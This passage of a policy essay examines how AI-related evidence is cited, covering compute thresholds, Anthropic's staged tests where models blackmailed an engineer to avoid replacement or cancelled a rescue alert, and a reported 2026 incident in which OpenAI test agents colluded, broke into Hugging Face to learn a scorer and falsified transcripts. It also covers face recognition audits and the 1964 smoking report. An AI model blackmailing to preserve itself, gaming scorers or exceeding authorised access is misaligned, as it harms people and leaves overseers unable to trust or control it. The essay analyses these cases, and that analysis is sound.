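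Heim and Koessler still preferred training computation as a starting point for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and the company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model. Training also costs more as computation increases, so a threshold spares small firms. Tests of what a model can do are much better evidence of risk, but nobody can run them until the model exists. Heim and Koessler therefore wanted the threshold to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models, and the test results to decide which safeguards they need.

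EU law already uses a threshold this way for social media. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they create for society, although reaching that number does not in itself make a platform harmful.

Heim and Koessler complained that Hooker had described the existing rules inaccurately. Their complaint was fair for the American order, which mostly required reports. It is harder to defend for the EU's act, which also requires developers of models above the limit to reduce risks and protect the models against theft. Heim and Koessler hoped that detailed codes of practice would tie those duties to test results.

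A compute threshold needs to be more accurate when it triggers stricter requirements. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that requiring developers to register large models has little downside, even if many turn out to be harmless, because the government learns who is building what. The same argument would not justify banning a model because of the number of operations used to train it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says that compute thresholds should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

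### Computation after training

The defence was strongest while nearly all the computation went into pre-training, the long first run on general text. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only that run. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much computation, and they doubted that improvements made after pre-training would let a model catch up with one trained with orders of magnitude more computation. They already knew of estimates that such improvements could help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation.

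Since late 2024, developers have released models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. This made it riskier to follow Heim and Koessler's advice to ignore later training, but legislators had not taken that advice anyway. The preamble to the EU's act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data in the total, and California's law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

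These totals leave out the computation a model uses while answering. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token. If it writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning instead of a 500-token answer, it uses 100 times as much computation and may solve a much harder problem, but the total counted under the law stays at 6.3 × 10^24. Hooker raised this objection before reasoning models appeared, and it has held up better than her comparison of large and small models.

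*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the main threats to thresholds, along with distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a more capable one. The smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability with far less computation. New York's legislators anticipated this in their 2025 bill, which also covered models distilled from a regulated one if the computation cost more than $5 million.

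A threshold on training computation probably still covers the leading developers, because the companies with the most capable models also tend to have the largest training runs. It is more likely to miss a small model trained on the output of one of theirs. The threshold still works reasonably well for deciding which companies to question first, but it has become less useful for identifying which models could do harm.

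### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Some people have argued for watching the largest models because these models may acquire abilities nobody foresaw. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On one arithmetic test, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training computation reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23 operations for the same jump.

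Wei and colleagues did not claim that any ability requires a specific scale, and the highest figure in their list of examples was 2.5 × 10^24 operations, a quarter of the EU's threshold. Their paper therefore does not support a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 in particular.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a model must get all five digits of a sum right to earn a point. If it gets each digit right half the time, it earns the point only about 3% of the time. At 80% accuracy per digit, that rises to 33%, and at 90% to 59%. The model gets steadily better at digits, but its test score seems to jump suddenly from near zero. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit, the jumps disappeared. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities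 in one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scores.

Wei and colleagues had already accepted that scoring might explain part of the effect, and Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that they were not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities. An article from their university, Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, was less careful and, paraphrasing Schaeffer, said readers could perhaps "put that particular concern about AI to bed".

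Later work has not settled the question. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two sets of exam questions still rose sharply at a certain level of prediction error, even with continuous scores. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found abrupt changes during the training of small models, also using continuous measures. An official who cited only Wei and colleagues, or only Schaeffer and colleagues, would present one side of an unresolved dispute as settled evidence.

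For safety, the all-or-nothing score is sometimes the right one. If a cyberattack has 20 steps and fails when any of them fails, the risk depends on how often a model completes all 20. Partial credit would help researchers anticipate the danger, but the danger to victims would still arrive just as quickly.

The Commission's stated reason for 10^25 relies on neither paper, since a government can want to monitor the most advanced models whether abilities appear gradually or suddenly. Both sides of the argument about thresholds have also cited unpredictability. Hooker used it to argue that no fixed number can be right, while Heim and Koessler used it to argue that regulators should prioritize models larger than any before them.

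### When a proxy passes for a finding

Compute thresholds can work like a legal driving age, provided that the people who apply them remember that the number is a rough proxy. Legislators choose a driving age because age is easy to check and roughly tracks the ability to drive safely, even though people do not become safe drivers on a particular birthday.

The EU act's drafters mostly treated its computation limit for systemic risk as provisional, since they made it a presumption that a developer can contest and the Commission can revise. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that the Commission has also called training computation an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". That phrase comes from guidelines on whether a model counts as general-purpose at all, for which the Commission uses a separate limit of 10^23, so quoting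 it as an admission about systemic risk would slightly misuse it.

The act's term for a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, "model with systemic risk", is less helpful because it sounds like the result of an investigation, when all anyone may have established is the amount of computation used in training. California's term, "frontier model", describes a model's place in the field and is less likely to be mistaken for a finding about its safety.

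The opposite mistake is to treat a model below the limit as safe. The model with 70 billion parameters falls below both the 10^25 and 10^26 limits, but we can't tell from that whether it would help someone write malicious software. A company that cited the model's low operation count as proof of safety would be encouraging people to treat an open question as settled.

Courts could make either mistake even if no law set a threshold. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that judges and regulators might use training computation to assess how risky a system is under existing law. A developer in such a case would not have the EU act's procedure for contesting the presumption, and would have to persuade the judge that the amount of computation was only a proxy for risk.

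## Staged tests in which models blackmail: from laboratory report to hearing

To learn how a model will behave in use, which the number of training operations doesn't show, developers stage situations and record what the model does. In 2025 Anthropic staged one in which a model could blackmail the person about to replace it. The company published results for 16 models, and within days members of Congress were asking one of its co-founders about the results.

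### A company that did not exist

Anthropic first ran the test on a single model, Claude Opus 4, and reported it in the model's system card in May 2025. The researchers told the model it was an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to company emails. Some emails implied that another AI system would soon replace it, and others revealed that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The researchers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. According to a press account quoted in NextDraft's *Opus Won*, the researchers had left the model only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail.

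Notebookcheck's *Anthropic's Opus 4 model resorts to blackmail* gives the blackmail rate as 84%. Anthropic wrote in its own report, as quoted by Quartz, that such behaviour appeared "only in exceptional circumstances" and that the designers had removed the model's other options to elicit it.

In June the company published similar tests of 16 models from several developers and called the behaviour "agentic misalignment". The highest blackmail rate was 96%. The Deep Dive's *AI Model Threatens Blackmail Over Affair in Company Safety Test* reports 95% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

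The researchers also tested a version in which the executive was trapped, and some models cancelled the emergency alert that would have saved him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic study, includes a transcript from a version in which the model was assigned the goal of serving American interests and the company's new leaders had other priorities. In its written reasoning, the model called using the affair "an ethical gray area" and then cited the high stakes.

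### Three wordings at one hearing

On 25 June 2025 a House committee held a hearing on competition with China in AI. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), by Anthropic's head of policy, describes the blackmail test in one paragraph and adds that models from every major developer had behaved similarly. Clark called the company in the test "fictional" and the situation "extreme", and wrote that blackmail was "not yet a behavior we see in the real world".

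Clark wrote only that Claude had attempted blackmail "in some scenarios", which made the result sound milder than the percentages would have. He didn't mention that the researchers had closed off the model's other options, and this made the blackmail sound more spontaneous. He then asked Congress to pay for federal testing of AI models, which is a sensible response to such a result. He also wrote that the United States could manage this kind of risk at home but not in China. The experiment doesn't support that contrast, since American models had blackmailed too.

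In the transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025), Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, called the research an "experiment" but described it as a story about an AI named Alex and a human named Kyle. He asked Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark to confirm that Alex "chose to save itself and, essentially, kill the human". Kyle was a character in invented emails, and Alex was a name the researchers had given to existing models. Clark answered that models "sometimes" take such actions in extreme test scenarios. Krishnamoorthi said that the answer was therefore yes, and Clark replied, "Correct." If someone quoted only the question and that last word, Clark would appear to confirm that an AI had chosen to kill a person.

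Neal Dunn, a Republican, was more careful. He was unsure whose model had done it, but he told the committee, "I emphasized it was an experiment". He then asked whether he should worry that his own computer might use his banking data against him. Clark told him not to worry, because AI companies do this research and publish it. Dunn replied that he wasn't sure he felt a lot better. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger thezvi objected that publishing the research doesn't explain why nobody should worry. The objection is fair, because a company can publish research on a problem without having solved it.

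Fortune (2025) had used both kinds of wording within a few lines. Its summary placed the blackmail "in a fictional test", but the article's first sentence said that the model "often resorts to blackmail when threatened with being replaced". Someone who remembers only that sentence may conclude that AI blackmails people, although the people in the test were fictional. The next sentence mentioned the fictional scenario, but a politician's aide might not copy it into a briefing.

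Politicians have also raised the risk of losing control of AI without relying on a laboratory result. In January 2026 Lord Fairfax asked the British government what it was doing to keep advanced AI controllable. In his question, printed by the House of Lords Library, he quoted the head of MI5 on "potential future risks" from autonomous systems, keeping the qualifier "potential".

### Chimpanzees and chatbots

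In July 2025, 12 researchers at the UK AI Security Institute criticised research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend. The blackmail test is part of this research. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares the research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

The ape language research began with great excitement. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. But researchers tended to record the most impressive moments without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace instead documented every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. The funding disappeared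 after Terrace published his results.

Summerfield and colleagues saw the same reliance on anecdote in AI research. Many people have heard that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind, but fewer know that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model, which couldn't browse the web itself.

They also argued that many studies lack a control condition, a comparison case that could rule out a more ordinary explanation. Suppose a model is told both to finish a set of problems and to shut itself down, and it sometimes keeps working. A researcher may report that it resists shutdown. But a model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver in the same way, and no one would consider that dangerous.

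Their last complaint was about mentalistic language, which describes a program in terms of beliefs and desires. They quoted as an example Anthropic's statement that models were "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions". They compared a model, which can play many roles, to an actor, whose performance as a gangster tells us little about how the actor behaves at home.

Anthropic reported blackmail rates for 16 models, so its study is hard to criticize as anecdotal, but the criticism that it was contrived is much stronger. Summerfield and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic had acknowledged in its supplementary material that the story blocked the model's other options and put it under strong pressure. The blackmail rates therefore don't show what the models would have done in a more ordinary situation.

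The critics also erred by citing METR's seven-month doubling time without mentioning software or the 50% success rate, as the White House's economists later did in their text.

### Showing that something can happen

Researchers who run staged tests can reply that they are trying to find dangerous behaviour before it hurts anyone. One convincing example is enough to show that a behaviour is possible, and waiting for it to occur outside a test would mean waiting until someone was harmed. The Deep Dive reports that Jan Leike, Anthropic's head of safety, told Axios that "this work is very needed".

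Summerfield and colleagues anticipated this reply. They agreed that anecdotes can reveal worst cases, but argued that researchers must still measure how reliably a behaviour recurs, and should not accept weaker evidence just because a danger is serious. They also distinguished capability (whether a model can do something) from propensity (whether it tends to do it).

The interesting result of the blackmail test was that models made threats without being instructed to blackmail anyone. The test showed little about capability, because nobody doubts that a chatbot can compose a threat. The scenario offered so few alternatives that it came close to an instruction, but it did not dictate the outcome, since Opus 4 did something else in 16% of its runs.

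The percentages are easy to misread as the frequency of blackmail in ordinary use. Engineers who crash a car into a wall learn what happens to the car at that speed, and no one takes the result for an accident rate. The expected number of real cases depends on three quantities:

expected cases = number of uses × share of uses in which the situation arises × blackmail rate in that situation

If people use a model as an office assistant 100 million times, a situation like the one in Anthropic's test arises once in every million uses, and the model blackmails someone in 80% of those situations, there will be 80 cases of blackmail. If the situation arises only once in a billion uses, the expected number is 0.08, so there will probably be none. Anthropic measured only how often models blackmail once the situation arises, and only in the scenarios it wrote. A legislator can cite the test as a reason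 to look for such behaviour, or to restrict what an AI assistant may do unsupervised, but not as an estimate of how many people AI will blackmail.

### What retraining changed

In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues offered an explanation for this behavior. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 had consisted of conversations, with almost no practice in using software tools. On an unfamiliar kind of task, the model probably fell back on patterns from the text it had first learned from, including science fiction about disloyal machines, and continued the test as if it were a dramatic story. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

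This explanation partly supports the comparison with an actor. But unlike an actor, a model that plays a blackmailer and has access to a real email account would really send the threat.

The researchers then tried to train the behaviour away, first with about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted temptations much like those in the tests. This reduced Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across three staged tests (blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. A small set of conversations in which users asked for advice about their own dilemmas worked as well as 28 times as many staged examples, and the model trained on these conversations did better on a separate, broader audit.

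These experiments supply some of the comparisons that Summerfield and colleagues had asked for. The behaviour changed systematically with the training, which suggests that the original result was more than a fluke. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in these tests, so an official who quotes the 84% figure today is describing an older model, from May 2025.

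Quoting the zero as proof of safety would be just as misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also came close to zero after training on situations similar to the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in very different situations. A model can learn to pass a test without becoming much safer elsewhere. Even a model with no failures in 1,000 runs could have a true failure rate of about 3 in 1,000. Kutasov and colleagues wrote that their result did not guarantee safety in all situations. They were also assessing their own company's models, and the improvement is not evidence about other developers' models.

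### An incident nobody staged

In July 2026, some of the tens of thousands of AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder, following OpenAI's first account, reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test.

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to take the answers. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat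 had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible.

The difference in motive matters to anyone trying to prevent a repeat, though it may not matter much to Hugging Face. A developer worried about stolen answers would guard them. METR's account also gives developers a reason to check that tasks are possible and to keep agents from communicating.

METR's conclusion about motive is not settled evidence either. Because there were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them long, the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. They inferred the motive largely from the written reasoning in the transcripts, and Summerfield and colleagues had warned that such text may only partly reflect how a model arrives at its actions. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR wrote that, except where noted, the company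 had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

The incident confirms the broader warning in Clark's testimony that AI systems can take harmful actions their creators did not intend. Agents joined the attack on a real company even though they had recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. Clark offered the reassurance that blackmail had happened only in experiments, but the same can no longer be said of harmful unauthorised action in general.

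METR describes the agents in the July incident as seeking a passing score, and says some of them risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to gain information for the others. The incident does not confirm that models blackmail people or that they act to avoid replacement.

The test also does not show how often agents would join such an attack. Roughly 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board, or 58%, took part, but they had read each other's messages, so their choices were not independent. Most of the tens of thousands of agents launched in the test did not join the board. The 58% therefore describes an unusual group under unusual conditions, much as Anthropic's 84% did.

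According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, and wanted developers to log them and investigate the worst. In an August letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, members of the House noted that Anthropic had disclosed three occasions when Claude models gained unauthorised access to the internet, and complained that the company had not released the logs. If developers routinely collected such logs and also counted how often agents ran without trouble, the records would show how common such behaviour is far better than another staged test would.

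Politicians soon settled on the word "rogue". The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal announced in *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026) that agents "went rogue" to carry out a major breach and conceal their operations. METR's report supports the claim of concealment, since METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The word "rogue" is more doubtful because it suggests that the agents had abandoned their assignment, whereas METR found them trying to get a passing score on it by illegitimate means.

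A Senate subcommittee used the same word in the title of a hearing on 30 September. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, said that Sam Altman had declined to testify, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Hawley argued that developers should pay for damage their systems cause: "if you break it, you pay for it." His argument doesn't depend on the blackmail test or on a theory of what the agents wanted, because Hugging Face could show that someone had broken into its systems.

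## Face recognition errors: a disputed finding that a public agency tested

Members of Congress who asked about AI blackmail had to rely on a company's own tests. In an earlier dispute over whether face recognition makes more mistakes with women and people with dark skin, Congress could eventually rely on a public agency that had been testing the software since 1999.

### Portraits of 1,270 politicians

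Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested commercial software that labels a face in a photo as male or female. The two standard photo collections they examined consisted mostly of light-skinned people, so they built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped into lighter and darker halves. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The products gave the wrong label at these rates:

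| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so an error rate of a third is very poor. The products' overall accuracy, between 87.9% and 93.7%, had hidden the problem.

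The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru separately examined the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and included people of many skin types. In this group, Microsoft's product mislabelled 23.8% of darker-skinned women and no one else. This makes photo quality an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that skin colour itself caused the errors. The researchers suggested that face shape or ways of presenting gender might also matter.

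The disputed finding came from tests of gender classification, in which software takes one photo and picks a label. Those tests did not measure whether software can tell who someone is. Face recognition compares two photos, scores how similar the faces are, and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold set by the operator. It can make a *false positive*, a match between two different people, or a *false negative*, a failure to match two photos of the same person. Face recognition is called *verification* when it compares a person with one stored face, as a phone does with its user, and *identification* when it searches a whole database for a face, as police do.

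Buolamwini and Gebru left verification and identification to future work. But the introduction to *Gender Shades* describes police searches and the danger of a wrongful accusation based on security footage, which encouraged readers to connect the paper's numbers with policing. The introduction also cites a 2012 study that was more direct evidence about police searches than the paper's own results. That study found that recognition systems used by American police were less accurate for women, Black people and young adults.

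### Amazon's reply

Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* to see whether public criticism had made the companies improve. It apparently had, since the three companies' overall error rates had fallen by 5.72 to 8.3 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit had not named did much worse. Amazon's Rekognition mislabelled 31.37% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's product mislabelled 22.50%.

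Matt Wood, who ran AI at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, called the paper and a newspaper article about it "misleading". Wood (2019), in *Thoughts on recent research paper and associated article on Amazon Rekognition*, objected that the researchers had used facial analysis as a stand-in for facial recognition, which is a separate tool. He also wrote that the researchers had not shared their confidence levels and that AWS could not reproduce their results. AWS's own test of facial recognition had found "exactly zero false positive matches" at the recommended threshold of 99%.

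Wood was right that the two tasks differ, but that difference also meant Amazon's recognition test could not refute an audit of gender labels. A count of zero false positives also means little without the number of missed matches, because a stricter threshold produces fewer false positives but more missed matches. Amazon also sold both features under one name, Rekognition. WHYY's *Researchers say Amazon face-detection technology shows bias* noted that the company's website credited Rekognition with helping an Oregon sheriff's office identify suspects. The article called the audited products "facial-recognition technology", but its headline used the term for a third task, face detection, which means finding a face in a picture.

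ITIF, a technology think tank, dismissed the allegations as "more fiction than fact" in its *Note to Press* (2019) because reporters had confused facial analysis with facial recognition. Reporters had confused the two, but the dismissal went too far, because their mistake gave no reason to think that facial recognition worked equally well for everyone.

### The hearings of 2019

The House Oversight Committee held a hearing on face recognition on 22 May 2019. When Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez asked Buolamwini which group the algorithms worked best for, Buolamwini answered white men. This was nearly right for gender classification, although Face++ had done very slightly better with darker-skinned men. But the committee was discussing recognition, and a listener would have had no reason to suspect that the best-known numbers came from a different task.

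A month later, Buolamwini (2019) cited both audits in a footnote to her written testimony to the House science committee. The full title of *Gender Shades* includes the words "gender classification", so a careful aide could have noticed from the footnote that this task differed from face recognition. Many people that year used the audits as evidence about recognition, which was citation diversion in Greenberg's sense.

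Some arguments for restricting the technology did not depend on its error rate, so no accuracy test could settle them. San Francisco barred its own agencies from using face recognition that May, partly because its supervisors feared constant government monitoring, which would be just as worrying if the software never made a mistake. Buolamwini had made a similar point in a letter to Amazon, quoted by FedScoop, writing that even "completely flawless" products would not reduce the potential for abuse.

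### 189 algorithms and 18 million photos

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, published its test in December 2019. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms, most of them commercial, from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos were American police mugshots and pictures from applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots had a record of race. For the other photos, the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute and limited the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

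For many algorithms, the false positive rate was 10 to more than 100 times as high for some groups as for others, whereas false negative rates usually differed less than threefold. In the immigration photos, false positives were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rate, and African American and Asian people also had raised rates. With most algorithms, women had two to five times as many false positives as men. Children and old people had more false positives than middle-aged adults.

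There were important exceptions. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, probably because their developers had trained them on more such faces. The researchers could detect no difference in false positives between groups for some developers' database search algorithms. With the mugshots, Black people had the lowest false negative rate, which readers of *Gender Shades* would not have expected.

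Grother and colleagues wrote that the two MIT audits "did not evaluate face recognition algorithms", although people had widely cited them as evidence against such algorithms. They also called the audits a "cautionary tale", because the results showed that group membership can greatly affect how face-processing software performs and that developers' software differs a lot. People who cited *Gender Shades* against police searches had therefore used the wrong evidence, although their suspicion turned out to be right about most algorithms.

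### What each side took from the report

The American Civil Liberties Union, which opposed police use of face recognition, said government scientists had confirmed that the technology was flawed and biased. Its statement left out the algorithms that had no detectable gap between demographic groups. Newspapers reported that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times as likely as white men to be misidentified. But the 100-fold difference that Grother and colleagues highlight is between immigration photos of people born in different countries, and does not estimate the difference between Black and white Americans in a police database.

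The Security Industry Association (2020), whose members sell the technology, said the report's most significant message was that face recognition performs "far more effectively" across racial groups than people had heard. The association's complaint about misleading conclusions was reasonable, but Grother and colleagues had named the large gaps in false positives as their main result. They also refused to average across algorithms, which they compared to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. They warned that general statements about face recognition will not always be correct, but both the industry and its critics made them.

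The association had a better argument in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*. It took an algorithm that falsely matched Black women ten times as often as white men, and pointed out that the higher rate was still only 0.1%. That is reassuring for unlocking a phone, where the software makes one comparison. A search of a database makes many. If the software compares the photo with each of N people separately, the chance of at least one false match is:

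P = 1 − (1 − m)^N

Here m is the false match rate for a single comparison. Suppose a shop keeps a watchlist of 1,000 people, all of the same sex and race as the customer whose face it checks. If the false match rate is 0.01% for white men and 0.1% for Black women, the software will flag an innocent white man about 10% of the time and an innocent Black woman about 63% of the time. A sensible operator would use a stricter threshold for a list this long, but would have to know about the difference between the groups' rates to set it correctly. The formula doesn't apply to every search algorithm, because some work differently.

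The 100-fold figure is also a poor guide to errors in many police investigations. Investigators often set no threshold and have the software return a fixed number of candidates, say 50, per search. If the person isn't in the database, all 50 are wrong, whatever the person's race. A human reviewer then decides whether to pursue any of them, and Grother and colleagues did not test reviewers. Police in Michigan and New Jersey arrested two innocent Black men, Robert Williams and Nijeer Parks, after wrong matches. Neither the industry's 0.1% nor the critics' factor of 100 can be used to predict how often such arrests will happen.

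### The gaps now

Gaps in error rates between demographic groups remain large in some products but are much smaller in others. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, which the agency updated in December 2025, compares two algorithms for searching databases. One falsely matched East Asian women about 200 times as often as Eastern European women, and West African women about 19 times as often. With the other, no group's false match rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

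The gap of 200 times between East Asian and Eastern European women is partly due to the makeup of the test database. It held 94,115 East Asian women but only 27,994 Eastern European women, so an East Asian woman had over three times as many chances of resembling someone in it. Correcting for this reduces the gap to about 60 times. The same correction raises the figure for West African women, a small group in the database, from 19 times to about 50.

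Age and sex widen the range further. In *Face Recognition*, a June talk, Grother (2026) showed that a 2023 algorithm falsely matched about one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, compared with one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35. Critics have complained that NIST's photos are too good to represent real use. But poor photos mainly cause false negatives, and the agency replied that these gaps appear even in good photos. It blamed developers who don't train on diverse faces or try to equalise false positives.

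The leading algorithms are now very accurate overall, and some developers have worked on the gaps since 2019. A police department choosing a product can look up the product's record in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a public table that lists the ratio between the worst and best groups for each algorithm tested in verification. In May 2026 Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that gaps were also shrinking in software that estimates people's ages. Citing that as progress in recognition would confuse the two tasks again.

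### Why NIST could run the test

NIST already had staff, agreed definitions of error and a procedure that developers knew before face recognition errors became a political argument. It had been publishing some results by demographic group since 2017. Developers handed over finished software without revealing how it worked, and agreed in advance that NIST could publish the results. The agency tested the software on millions of government photos that developers could not see or train on. Official records showed which photos belonged to the same person, so NIST could check the software's answers.

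This arrangement had weaknesses. Participation was voluntary, and Amazon did not submit Rekognition, so NIST could not check the company's claim of zero false positives. A public programme can also miss a problem that its data don't cover. NIST had tested gender classification in 2015, but Buolamwini and Gebru pointed out that none of the ten places in its analysis by country was in Africa or the Caribbean. The two researchers used portraits from parliamentary websites and found a problem that NIST had missed.

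Some of these conditions hold for today's general AI models. A tester doesn't need to know how a model works, and outside organisations such as METR already run and publish tests. But access often depends on an agreement with the developer, as it did when METR investigated the OpenAI agents. It is also harder to keep the test secret, because someone testing a closed model usually has to send the questions to the developer's computers, whereas NIST could run submitted software on photos it kept to itself. Testers can avoid this problem when a model's weights are public.

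The biggest difference from testing face recognition is that testers may not know the right answer. A program can check whether a model has fixed a piece of software, so an agency could test coding much as NIST tests face recognition. But no existing records show whether a chatbot would help a novice produce a virus, and even Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial was too small to settle that. To test for blackmail, an agency would first have to decide which situations are realistic, a question behind much of the disagreement among researchers. It could keep its scenarios secret and give every developer's model the same ones, but it would still have to defend its choice.

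## Tobacco: an expert committee and an industry that cultivated doubt

Doctors who suspected in the 1950s that cigarettes caused lung cancer had no records that could confirm it, as NIST had when it checked face recognition software. They also couldn't make people smoke for 30 years to find out, so they had to compare people who already smoked with people who didn't. In 1962 Luther Terry, the US Surgeon General and head of the Public Health Service, set up a committee to decide what those comparisons proved.

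In 1957 a study group from the main American cancer and heart organisations had already called smoking a cause of lung cancer "beyond a reasonable doubt", and Terry's predecessor had said much the same by 1959. According to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* (Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta, 2006), health campaigners therefore saw the new committee as another delaying tactic.

### Ten people without a public opinion

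Terry asked health organisations, federal agencies and the tobacco industry to help him set the rules for membership. *Clearing the Air* (LeMaistre, Shopland and Farber, 2024), whose three writers all served on the committee or its staff, describes what followed. The organisations' representatives drew up a list of 155 scientists and doctors who had taken no strong public position on smoking. Each organisation could strike out any name for any reason, and together they struck out five, none at the industry's request. Peter Hamill, the committee's medical coordinator, then picked ten men, including two whom the industry's own research body had first proposed.

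Terry's office enforced the rule strictly. Terry had named Herman Kraybill executive director, but Kraybill lost the post before the first meeting, after telling a reporter that the evidence "definitely suggests that tobacco is a health hazard". Nobody replaced him, so Hamill did both jobs until exhaustion and three ruptured discs forced him to take medical leave.

The rule also kept out most of the people who knew the subject best, including Ernst Wynder and Cuyler Hammond, who had run major studies of smoking. David Rutstein of Harvard complained to the White House that the government seemed to want "a popularity contest". Donald Shopland, who joined the staff straight from school, recalled in an interview with the Cancer History Project that many of the members smoked. Only one of the ten, Leonard Schuman, was an epidemiologist. Shopland said that the surgeon drafting the cancer chapter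 had put too much emphasis on heredity, and Schuman took 30 days off work to redo it.

The committee made up for some of the missing expertise by consulting more than 150 outside specialists, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*. It reviewed about 7,000 articles. A book of nearly 1,000 pages, published with tobacco money, summarised more than 6,000 of the older ones. Most of the consultants who checked the book thought its conclusions were biased, so the committee used it only as a guide to the literature and went back to the original studies.

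### From association to cause

Tobacco companies had long argued that statistics could not prove causation. They pointed to the rules for infectious diseases, which require doctors to find the microbe in every case. Smoking could never count as a cause of lung cancer under that test, because some people who get the disease have never smoked. In June 1963 Hamill met three specialists for three days to work out a better test. On the last evening one of the specialists, Reuel Stallones, wrote four criteria on the inner wrapper of a packet of Lucky Strikes, and the others added a fifth.

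By these criteria, a link is more likely to be causal if different researchers keep finding it (consistency), if it is large (strength), if the exposure is associated with a particular disease (specificity) and if the exposure comes before the disease (temporality). The link should also fit what else is known about the disease, for example that heavier smokers fare worse (coherence).

Parascandola and colleagues examined how the committee applied the criteria to four cancers. They pooled the odds ratios below from studies that compared patients with people who did not have the disease. The mortality ratios are the committee's and come from seven studies that followed people over time. Each is the smokers' death rate divided by the non-smokers'.

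| Cancer | Odds ratio | Mortality ratio | Called causal in 1964 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lung | 5.43 | 10.8 | Yes |
| Larynx | 4.52 | 5.4 | Yes |
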